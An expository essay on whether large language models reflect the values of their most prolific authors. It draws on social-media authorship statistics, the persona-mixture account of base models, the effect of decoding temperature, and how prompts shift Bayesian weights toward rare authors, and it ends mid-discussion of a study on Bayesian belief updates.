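# Do language models speak for their most prolific authors? The persona-mixture reply

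## How a few prolific writers could set a language model's values

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about politics, religion and family conflicts, and the answers contain opinions and attitudes, referred to here as the model's values. Those values come initially from the writing, most of which was produced by a small share of people. So a model might end up speaking for its most prolific authors and hardly anyone else. The persona-mixture reply is an answer to that worry, and both depend on a few facts about how training works.

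### What training counts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training is next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant through post-training, a later round of training on chosen answers, ratings or rewards. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes post-training as a way of modifying a next-token predictor for useful tasks. The prompt is the text a user gives the finished model to continue or answer.

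Training pushes down a quantity called the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is everything before it. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to what actually came next. It is a plain average, so every token counts the same, and nothing in the formula records who wrote what. But one can sort the tokens by author, and then the same average reads

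$$L = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{T}\,L_a$$

with n_a for the number of tokens by author a and L_a for the model's average loss on them. An author's weight is n_a/T, which is just that author's share of the text. Somebody with a million words in the pile weighs a thousand times as much as somebody with a thousand.

A model that got this loss as low as possible would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls the empirical next-token distribution. Suppose a phrase appears a thousand times in the data and the word "freedom" follows it 800 times. The best prediction for "freedom" is then 80 percent, whether 800 people wrote those sentences or one person did.

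(A qualification: n_a counts words in the training run, which is a different thing from words written. Developers throw text away, strip out duplicates, filter for what they consider quality, and feed some sources in more often than others. The team behind *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a model built around Tamil, removed exact duplicates across 68 datasets and then changed the recipe between two stages of training. Project Madurai, a collection of Tamil literature, went from 0.2 to 1.4 percent of the tokens. A poet in that collection became seven times as heavy without writing a line.)

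### How few people write how much

Twitter is the best-documented case because Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, linked survey answers to real accounts. For *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) surveyed 2,791 American adults who had agreed to share their Twitter handles, in November and December 2018. The median user tweeted twice a month. The median among the most active tenth was 138 tweets a month, and that tenth wrote an estimated 80 percent of all tweets by American adults. The average member of the top tenth therefore wrote 36 times as many tweets as the average member of the rest.

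Pew repeated the analysis with 3,518 users and their tweets from November 2019 to September 2020. *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (Pew Research Center, 2020) reports that the most prolific tenth wrote 92 percent of the tweets. Unlike the first study, this one left out private accounts, so the rise from 80 to 92 percent may not be a trend.

Political text comes from even fewer people. *National Politics on Twitter*, which Pew Research Center published in October 2019, analyzed 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 survey respondents had posted over the year to June 2019. A machine-learning classifier identified 13 percent of the tweets as being about national politics, and 10 percent of users wrote 97 percent of those. Pew classed users as prolific political tweeters if they had posted at least ten tweets and at least a quarter of their tweets were political. This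 group made up 6 percent of users and wrote 73 percent of the political tweets. The median user never tweeted about national politics (Hughes 2019, *A small group of prolific users account for a majority of political tweets*).

The 97 percent figure has since reappeared. In a paper that compares social media to a funhouse mirror, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that online platforms amplify extreme voices and mute moderate ones. TechSpot reported their supporting statistic as 10 percent of users producing around 97 percent of political tweets. Because this matches Pew's number exactly, it is safer to treat it as a repeat of the 2018–19 finding than as a second measurement.

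Other sites are lopsided too, though by different amounts. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) analyzes all Reddit comments from 2021, month by month. In a typical month, about ten million people commented. A fifth of them wrote 84 percent of the comments, and about half commented exactly once. Bigger forums were more unequal than small ones. To check whether this was only because a big forum has more chances to include a very prolific commenter, the researchers simulated forums with randomly drawn or reshuffled users. The effect disappeared in the simulations, so something about large forums does concentrate commenting among fewer people.

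Sorin Matei and Brian Britt analysed every Wikipedia edit from the site's first ten years, 2001 to 2010. The top 1 percent of editors produced about 80 percent of the content, according to Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017). VICE gives a more exact figure of 77 percent, from 250 million edits. The people in that 1 percent change over the years. Comments on South Korean news are much less concentrated. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) examined 260 million comments on the portal Naver News from 2008 to 2020 and found that the top tenth of commenters wrote half of them. Politics was the most unequal topic.

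Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) review this literature in the preprint *The Tip of the Iceberg*. A small minority produces most political content while the majority reads and keeps quiet, a pattern they call the production–consumption gap and describe as consistent across time, platforms and cultures. They worry that citizens and social scientists mistake the visible minority for the whole public. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, stresses that such misreadings can reach legislators and people who never go on social media. The preprint is about human readers, but a program that learns from the posts, with no opinion poll to check them against, is in a similar position.

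These studies each count writers on a single platform, but a training corpus blends many sources. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic material, partly because commercial developers rarely say what is in theirs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still described the origins of such data as opaque. Nobody appears to have published an author-by-author count of a full training corpus. The closest is *AboutMe* (2024), a study of websites with a page describing their owner. Most of those sites belonged to organisations, and most of the individuals worked in creative or media-related jobs.

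At thirty tokens a tweet, the heavy tweeter with 138 tweets a month writes about 50,000 tokens a year, less than half an ordinary novel. The most prolific authors in a whole corpus are therefore more likely to be novelists, journalists and company web teams than people who argue on Twitter, and the 80 and 97 percent figures don't measure concentration in the corpus. Authorship there is almost certainly concentrated to some degree, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much, and perhaps nobody inside them has counted.

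### The worry, premise by premise

With that in hand, the argument goes:

1. A small share of people write most of the text.
2. Training weights text by volume, so those people supply most of what the model learns from.
3. The most prolific writers differ in their values from everybody else.
4. So the model takes on the values of its most prolific writers.

The first premise is well supported for platforms and a reasonable guess for the corpus. The second follows almost by arithmetic, though developers discard some text and repeat some. The third is an empirical claim about people. It is the premise most easily accepted without scrutiny, but it needs scrutiny because if prolific writers think much as other people do, their share of the text makes little difference.

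Pew's first Twitter study tests this directly by comparing the survey answers of heavy and light users. The differences in opinion are small. Among the most active tenth of users, 61 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 60 percent of the rest. In both groups, 64 percent said that Black people are treated less fairly than white people. Seventy percent of the most active tenth and 65 percent of the rest said that immigrants strengthen the country, while 69 percent and 62 percent said that women still face significant obstacles.

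Weighting opinions by tweets instead of by people raises the top tenth's share from 10 percent to 80 percent. If the more prolific people within each group hold the same views as the less prolific ones, this moves the pooled opinion by 70 percent of the gap between the two groups, or three and a half points on immigration and about five on women's obstacles. By comparison, Twitter users as a whole stood nine points away from the general public on the immigration question, so whether someone used the site at all was a better guide to their opinion than how much they posted there.

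In the 2020 study, 69 percent of the top tenth were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26 percent were on the Republican side. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) found a later reversal, using two waves of a large national election survey and weighting respondents by how often they said they posted. Among posts on Twitter, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 points in 2020, but Republican voters had a modest lead by 2024. Because these are people's own reports of their posting, converted to a rough scale, the exact size of the swing should be treated with some caution, though its direction is hard to doubt. A corpus contains posts from many years, so anyone who says that models absorb the politics of prolific posters has to specify which year's posters they mean.

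The third premise has more support when applied to how strongly people hold their views and how they voice them. Törnberg found that on both Facebook and Twitter, in both years, the people who posted most about politics had the widest gap between their feelings for their own party and for the other one. Among Pew's prolific political tweeters, 55 percent placed themselves near either end of the ideological scale, compared with 28 percent of users who tweeted but not about politics. If everyone outside the prolific 6 percent answered like that second group, weighting people by how many political tweets they write would raise the share of strong ideologues by about 18 points, a much bigger shift than on any of the policy questions. Some of this difference follows from the definition, though, because Pew selected these people partly for how much they tweet about politics, and such people are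 unlikely to be lukewarm.

A cruder form of the premise is that people who publish a great deal tend to be loud, sure of themselves and fond of attention, and that a model trained on their writing will learn these traits too. As a description of writers in general this is mostly a joke, but it has some truth for news commenters. Kim and Noh ran a classifier over a sample of their Korean comments and rated 61 percent of those by the least active commenters as civil, compared with 40 percent for the most active 1 percent. The share rated hateful was about 6 percent for the least active and 15 percent for the most active.

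Prolific writers also differ from site to site. In Pew's 2018 sample, 65 percent of the most prolific tenth were women. *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues. The heaviest contributors there tended to be men with a strong interest in politics, according to a summary by the science news service idw.

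The third premise is therefore weak as a claim about which side prolific writers are on, but considerably stronger as a claim about how heated their writing is. A model that simply absorbed the writing of its most prolific online contributors would probably be more partisan and ruder than the average user, but it isn't obvious in advance which side it would favor.

### Writing for the machines

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether to use the same mechanism himself. He asks whether a good essay he wrote for atheism would make future models trained on it lean towards atheism. His first answer is that companies will never leave religion to the corpus, and that whatever they train in afterwards will outweigh the essay. Then he supposes they do leave it to the corpus. If a model takes "a weighted average of the religious opinion of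 all text in its corpus", his essay will have a negligible effect, and the only people with any influence will be the few who add enormous amounts of text, say by publishing 5,000 related novels. If the model thinks the question through for itself, a sufficiently capable one will get further than his essay could take it. The essay makes almost no difference in either case, so anyone who hopes to influence models by writing well needs a theory on which models do something between averaging their corpus and reasoning for themselves.

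The weighted average is the literal reading of premise 2. On that reading, even someone who flooded the corpus with novels would barely change the average. Five thousand novels of 100,000 words each come to perhaps 650 million tokens, or about one token in five thousand in a corpus the size of Dolma.

A model's opinions are always about particular subjects, and an author who wrote a modest share of all the text can still have written most of what there is on the subject he cares about. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of Cicero, who wrote 10 percent of all surviving Latin but 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Word for word, he used it about 21 times as often as the rest of surviving Latin literature. The essay concludes that ancient Romans look more devoted to their republic than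 they may have been, because so much of the evidence comes from one politician. Pew's numbers show the same pattern, with a tenth of users writing most of the tweets and nearly all of the political ones.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats this as an opportunity in *You Should Write More Online*. Gwern argues that people who keep their writing offline erase their facts, values and preferences from future models, while those who publish under a stable name may be writing themselves into the future. Gwern would pay to have the site included in training data. Gwern also mentions a "Gwern" mentor persona that current models tend to produce when a conversation turns to language models. Janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, traces the persona to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3, when almost nobody else was asking what it is like to be such a model. This is a secondhand anecdote,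 but if it is right, it resembles the Cicero case, because one person wrote much of what there was on a small subject.

Gwern's story is also hard to square with the idea that a model averages its authors, because the voice in it stays distinct and appears only when the text calls for it. The persona-mixture reply generalises from this case: a model that learns to predict many authors learns to write like each of them, and the text it is given determines which one. Prolific authors may have an advantage, but the model still contains the rarer perspectives, and a suitable prompt can elicit them.

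## Why a mixture of authors differs from an average of them

Suppose half the letters to a local newspaper demand a new bypass and the other half demand that the council drop it. A model that averaged the letter writers would produce a lukewarm letter about the bypass's good and bad points, which none of them wrote. If the model mixed them instead, it would produce an angry letter for the bypass half the time and an angry letter against it the other half. The persona-mixture reply depends on language models mixing their authors in this way.

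### The mixture equation

Stated exactly, the persona-mixture view is that a model's predictions are a weighted blend of what many different authors would write:

$$p(\text{text}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{a}p(\text{text}\mid a,\text{context})\;p(a\mid\text{context})$$

The left side is the probability the model assigns to a continuation of the text so far. On the right, the first factor is the probability that author a would continue that way, and the second is the probability that a is writing, given the context. Without any context, the second factor is the author's mixture weight, and training on raw text pushes it towards the author's share of that text. Anything in a prompt that hints at who is writing shifts the weights. This shift is called conditioning. A perspective is reachable if some feasible prompt makes the model express it.

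An "author" in the mixture is usually called a persona. A persona is a pattern of voice, beliefs and traits that may belong to a person, a type of person or a fictional character, so one novelist contributes many. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the equation with an integral over the speaker's hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same person in two moods counts as two personas.

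As a description of the training text, the equation is nearly a truism. Somebody wrote each passage, so adding up over everybody who might have written it gives the right total. It becomes a claim about a model only if the model's predictions match the text, and the training loss pushes them to do so. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p stands for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities. The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model towards the data, which are a mixture.

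Suppose 78 percent of the text answers a question with yes, and some documents answer it twice. An averaging model would predict yes with probability 0.78 both times, whatever the first answer was. About 34 percent of the documents it wrote would contradict themselves, which real authors seldom do. A mixing model uses the first answer as evidence about who is writing and predicts the second almost with certainty, which reduces its loss on that answer by about 0.76 bits. The reduction is small, but text offers many others like it, since an author's politics, spelling and mood on page one all help to predict page two.

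Kang and colleagues say that a model matches human writing in an idealised limit, when training has converged and the corpus is representative. The worry about prolific authors is that the corpus may not be representative.

### From simulators to persona mixtures

Janus, who traced the Gwern persona to its origin, wrote the best-known early version of the idea in a 2022 essay. Janus proposed calling models like GPT-3 "simulators" and the characters in their text "simulacra", and compared the models to the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match without favoring either. In the same way, a base model can write a character with goals and then write the rival who thwarts them.

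Later that year Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small version of such a mixture. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and doesn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and then had it generate new ones. Of the generated articles, 31 percent fitted a type A author, 33 percent fitted type B, and 36 percent fitted only type O.

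A network that averaged its authors would have mixed A and B statements, and nearly everything it wrote would have looked like type O. This network kept each article to one author's beliefs and produced each type of article in roughly the proportion that its authors had written. It had also learned to infer the author's type. A simple classifier could recover the type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 percent of the time.

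Andreas concludes that only the individual authors such a network models hold beliefs about the propositions, and that the network as a whole holds none. He finds a real-world parallel in a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in it came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted good or bad ratings with 92 percent accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings. Holding that unit at its maximum or minimum controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

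Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up Janus's vocabulary and added an illustration from the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. A person would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, each of which rules out some candidates. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues likewise think of a chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows. They conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". If they are right, a base model has no single real opinion about immigration, just as the chatbot had no particular object in mind.

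The persona-mixture view is older than its name. Kang and colleagues call base models viewed this way "Persona Mixture Models" to distinguish them from post-trained assistants, which imitated human conversation less well in their experiments.

### Four meanings of "the majority voice"

People who say that a language model speaks with the majority voice can mean at least four things, which an invented example can help distinguish. A hundred authors write a corpus. Ten of them write 80 percent of the text, and the other ninety write the rest. Nine of the ten prolific authors would answer yes to a certain question, but only 27 of the other ninety, or 30 percent, would. Authors within each group write equal amounts and bring up the question equally often.

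| What one measures | Share of yes |
|---|---|
| Samples from a faithful model, with no hint of who is writing | 78% |
| Answers when the software always takes the likeliest one | 100% |
| Authors, one vote each | 36% |
| Samples when the prompt marks an ordinary author | 30% |

The first figure comes from putting the weights into the mixture equation: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The head count is 9 + 27 = 36.

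The example supports the main point of the persona-mixture reply, that the model has not adopted the view of the prolific ten. It answers "no" in 22 percent of samples, and 14 of those 22 percentage points come from the ordinary ninety. Each "no" also comes with the reasons, tone and other traits of the kind of author who would write it. When the prompt indicates an ordinary author, the model usually answers "no."

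But the example also shows a limit of the persona-mixture reply. The authors answer no by 64 to 36, yet yes outnumbers no by more than three to one in the unprompted samples. The model makes the minority position its usual answer, even with an unbiased training procedure and no errors in its predictions, because the mixture weights depend on the amount of text rather than the number of authors. No prompt in the table recovers the head count either. To recover it, somebody would have to sample prolific and ordinary authors separately and combine the results at ten parts to ninety, and those proportions have to come from a source outside the model, such as a census or survey.

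The weights also vary with the subject, as they did for Cicero and the word "republic". In the version of the mixture in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each author's weight depends on the input because lawyers, for example, comment more on law than other people do. A question is also context, so a model that receives one already weights its authors by how much they write on that subject.

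The sixty-point gap between the two groups makes the effect easy to see, but real gaps can be far smaller. With Pew's five-point gap on immigration, a faithful model takes the favourable view of immigrants in 69 percent of samples, compared with 65.5 percent of people who hold it. Always choosing the most likely answer adds another 31 points, bringing the share to 100 percent. On questions like this one, how the software picks an answer matters far more than who wrote the most.

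### How decoding turns a plurality into unanimity

A model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to choose each token. The main setting is the temperature. At temperature 1, as Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, point out, an ordinary language model's samples follow its own probabilities exactly. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T, so anything below 1 favours the option that was already ahead. In the invented example the odds of yes over no are 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1. Assuming that the answer is a single token, yes then comes up in

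- 78 percent of samples at temperature 1,
- 86 percent at 0.7,
- 93 percent at 0.5,
- 99.8 percent at 0.2.

At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable option, even if that option falls short of a majority. If three answers have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, greedy decoding always gives the first, although 60 percent of the text gives a different answer.

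The best reason for developers to lower the temperature is that it can make a model better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, capped the skill of the players whose games each model saw, and measured the models' skill in matches against a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500.

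Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move that most of them would choose is often sound. Sampling at low temperature picks that move over the scattered mistakes. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. They also proved that in their setting, where every player has equal weight, a model sampled at temperature 1 can never beat the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers put down to less variety in its data.

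Abreu and colleagues repeated the exercise with invented facts. They simulated a hundred experts, each of whom had only about a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote got more than 80 percent right under greedy decoding, while at temperature 1 such models stayed close to the accuracy of their sources. The improvement depends on the errors being independent. As they note, people who lack expertise often share the same misconception, and choosing the most common answer can't correct a mistake that most of the sources make.

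In chess, the answers that a vote discards are mostly blunders. On a question about religion or immigration, the same procedure discards views that a large part of the population holds, and there may be no correct answer to recover. The vote is also unfair, because authors get one vote per token they wrote. If each of the hundred authors had one vote, the result would be no, but greedy decoding returns yes.

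Greedy answers can also look firmer than they are. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, found that low temperature sharpens a model's choices but leaves the underlying uncertainty, which shows up as sensitivity to the prompt. Suppose a model gives yes a 52 percent probability under one wording of a question and 48 percent under another. At temperature 1, the answers to the two wordings are hard to tell apart. Under greedy decoding, one wording always gets yes and the other always gets no, so a researcher who tried only one would report a settled opinion.

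Settings other than temperature can also do this. Che and colleagues studied diffusion language models, a newer kind that begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. The default procedure of one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank, keeps the proposals with the highest probability and tries the others again later, so an unlikely word is more likely to be redrawn. The researchers estimate that this multiplies the odds of the leading option by about 2.3, enough to cut an option with a 40 percent chance to 22 percent. In the invented example, it would raise yes from 78 to 89 percent before any change in temperature. On 250 questions from an international opinion survey, such procedures also collapsed the spread of answers, and raising the temperature barely helped.

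(Their most striking number has a different cause. LLaDA put a 66 percent probability on a story's manager being a woman, yet wrote a female manager in only 21 percent of stories. A boost to the leading option can't explain that, since the leading option lost. Che and colleagues trace this sort of shift towards men to the order of writing: the procedure fills in the words it is surest of first, and these make a man more likely by the time it reaches the first pronoun.)

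The unanimity holds within a prompt but not necessarily across prompts. For comparison, Che and colleagues ran Qwen, an ordinary language model, on the same kind of story, and greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent. With greedy decoding, each prompt always produces the same story, but different occupations lead to different protagonists. So a developer who looks at many prompts may see a healthy variety, while everyone who asks a question in the same words gets the same answer.

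### "The prior is not the gears"

The most direct statement of the persona-mixture reply is a short comment on *The Soul of the Writer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay raises the cruder form of the worry, about loud and self-assured writers. The comment, the only one on the essay, begins, "The prior is not the gears."

The prior is the set of mixture weights, or how common each kind of author is in the training data. The gears are the features a model has learned to detect and use, such as a line of reasoning, a moral concern or a way of reading a situation. According to the comment, the prior need not have much effect on the gears. To predict text from all sorts of people, a model has to learn features of how all of them think, including, to some degree, the uncommon ones. Later training can then build an assistant from any of these features. For example, if a sufficiently powerful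 model learns to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion, it doesn't matter that most of the players in its data are worse, because later training can still use the features it learned from his games.

This is convincing as a claim about what a model contains. Andreas's network had to represent both the type A and the type B beliefs to predict its encyclopedia, and the model in the invented example has to be able to produce a good "no" even though it usually produces "yes". The chess analogy is weaker as a guide to what a model will do. Chess has an agreed measure of success, so a developer who wants Carlsen's features rather than an average club player's can reward winning, and further training will favour whatever wins. There is no such measure for views on religion or the family, so the features that dominate will be those that the mixture weights favour or those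 that the developer happens to reward.

The comment's claim also depends on the condition introduced by "if". An author with few words in the corpus contributes little to the loss, so a model of limited size gains little by learning that author well. The prior can therefore limit which gears exist at all. Carlsen is an odd counterexample, since he is among the most written-about chess players alive.

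### Predicting authors without simulating them

Critics of the simulator idea object that a model can predict text well without simulating the people who wrote it. One example is a page that shows a hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text and computed the code, a step that nobody can reverse in practice. A model reading from the beginning has to predict the text from the code, so retracing the writer's steps would not help, and any success would have to come from some other kind of computation. The critics suspect that the same is true of arithmetic, geography questions and much else, where a model may simply work out the answer.

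They are probably right about that, but the mixture equation still holds, because it describes only the model's output. A model can compute the probability that an author would continue a text in a certain way without running anything like a copy of that author. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that simulacra exist as distinct things inside a model. The persona-mixture reply requires only that, when the context points to a different author, the output change roughly as it would if that author were writing.

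There is some evidence that models do estimate their source. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict sequences from a small artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of the probability of each state, and for this process a plot of all the possible estimates forms a fractal. The researchers found very nearly the same fractal in the network's internal activity, although training had rewarded only next-token prediction. If the hidden states are authors, this running estimate is p(a | context) in the mixture equation. However, the experiment had only three states, far fewer than the millions of authors a language model would have to distinguish.

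Real models sometimes get this estimate wrong. Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3. In the prompt, the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death, and the model continued that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Many people writing about their mothers could plausibly write the continuation, but no single author would write both sentences, so the model behaved like an average of authors here.

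Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a different objection. He argues that language models are predictors rather than imitators. Predicting exactly what a person will write next is harder than being that person and writing it, because the predictor has to work out what the person is thinking. For example, someone asked for random syllables can produce any they like, but the predictor has to guess which ones. Similarly, an actress who could foresee all of your mistakes could play you perfectly, but she would not necessarily be as mistake-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor's intelligence is not limited to that of its authors, and that there is little reason to expect it to think as they do.

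Critics of this argument answer that real models have limited resources. Going through the steps that produce a person's systematic errors often takes less computation than predicting them any other way, and truly random errors aren't worth trying to predict. They add that the difficulty of a perfect score is weak evidence about a model that is far from perfect. The chess models don't resolve the dispute, because they surpassed their sources by voting at low temperature, which requires no deep insight into any individual player.

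Yudkowsky's argument mostly supports the reply on the question of whose perspectives a model can express, since a model that can predict both a devout farmer and an atheist blogger must have learned a good deal about each. But it undercuts the inference that a model consists only of its authors. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. The mixture equation can't establish this, because it describes only the text a model produces, not the process that produces it.

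Neither objection changes the mixture weights. A model that predicted all hundred authors very well, by whatever means, would still answer yes 78 percent of the time unless the prompt made an ordinary author more likely.

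## How a prompt picks out a rare author

In the invented example, the ninety ordinary authors wrote a fifth of the text. Without any clues from the prompt, the odds are therefore four to one that a prolific author is writing. If the prompt contains a phrase that ordinary authors use four times as often as prolific ones, the odds become even. A second such phrase makes them four to one in favour of an ordinary author. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It gives the persona-mixture reply its best argument, because it shows how little text can make up for a large disadvantage in volume.

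### How much text it takes

Odds multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. For a type of author a and a prompt x,

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(\neg a\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(\neg a)}+\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid a,x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid \neg a,x_{<t})}$$

where ¬a stands for everybody else. The left side is the log-odds that a is writing, given the prompt. The first term on the right is the log-odds before the prompt, which depends only on a's mixture weight. The sum then adds the evidence from each token, which is positive if a would be likelier than other people to write that token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

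Suppose a type of author wrote one millionth of the training text. Before any of the prompt is read, the log-odds that this type wrote it are about −13.8 nats. A probability of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, or +4.6 nats, so the prompt has to supply about 18.4 nats. If each token supplies 0.1 nats on average, which makes a typical token about 10 percent more likely from this author than from others, that takes 184 tokens, or around 140 words. Identifying an author ten times rarer takes only another 2.3 nats, or 23 more tokens.

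| Author's share of the text | Log-odds before the prompt | Tokens needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 138 |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 | 184 |
| 1 in a billion | −20.7 | 253 |

Author concentration makes a rare voice harder to reach, but the difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the imbalance. The 36-to-1 gap between Pew's heavy tweeters and other users is 3.6 nats, and 36 tokens of evidence, little more than one tweet, would cancel it.

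The probability rises suddenly, though. The one-in-a-million author has a probability of 1 percent after 92 tokens of prompt, 50 percent after 138, and 99 percent after 184. Someone who gave up after half the necessary text would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't contain the voice.

The figure of 0.1 nats per token is only illustrative, and one real case suggests a lower rate. Janus showed that the base version of GPT-4 could name Gwern, with 92 percent confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. If Gwern wrote a millionth of the training text (a guess), the comment supplied about 16 nats over perhaps 400 tokens, or 0.04 nats per token. At that rate, identifying the one-in-a-million author would take about 450 tokens, still less than a page of single-spaced text.

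### What the calculation assumes

The derivation needs three things to be true:

1. The model learned the author during training. If it didn't, there is nothing for the prompt to pick out.
2. The model shifts its weights roughly as Bayes' rule says it should.
3. The prompt separates this author from similar ones, as well as from people in general.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose another author has much the same style and interests as the rare author but wrote ten times as much, and each token of the prompt favours the rare author over this neighbour by only 0.01 nats. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the rare author then takes 6.9 nats, or 690 tokens, although 184 tokens were enough against all other authors as a whole, and a shorter prompt can produce the neighbour's writing instead.

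Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of separation for eight classic novelists in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one author, and compared how well the models predicted held-out books. The difference in loss between two authors' models on a book is the average evidence per token for one author over the other. In all ten repetitions, every held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model. The gap was small between L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote Oz books, and large between Thompson and Jane Austen.

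Both subject matter and style helped distinguish the authors. When Stropkay and colleagues masked the function words, such as "the" and "of", the models still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors from the rest. They distinguished five when only the function words were left, and three when only the parts of speech were left. A prompt that only describes an author's opinions therefore leaves out some of what would distinguish that author from a similar one. But the study used whole books by famous stylists, and two people who post on the same forum may be much harder to tell apart.

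### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

The idea that a prompt can pick out a rare author comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In the paper's account, the model infers which hidden "concept", here the format of a short biography, produced the examples, and continues accordingly. The paper's equation is the mixture equation with concepts in place of authors.

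Xie and colleagues proved that in an idealised setting, enough examples lead such a model to the best possible prediction, even though prompts look unlike ordinary documents. The proof makes much the same three assumptions as the log-odds calculation: the concept was in the training data, the model fits those data exactly, and the examples distinguish the concept from its rivals. They then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but more examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept or the prompt used a concept absent from training. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, which fits the theory less neatly. The order of independent examples carries no information, so an ideal reasoner who knew they were independent would ignore it.

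Later theory also supports the logarithm. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023, since updated) reports a 2024 proof that an ideal predictor's error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the prompt. Going from a thousand components to a million only doubles log N, so doubling the prompt's length keeps the bound the same.

Real models learn less from a prompt than they would under Bayes' rule. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one test, a speaker mentions a preference for reading social observers, and the model has to weigh William Shakespeare against Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. The researchers used the model's own probabilities to calculate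 how far this remark should move the log-odds, then measured how far it did.

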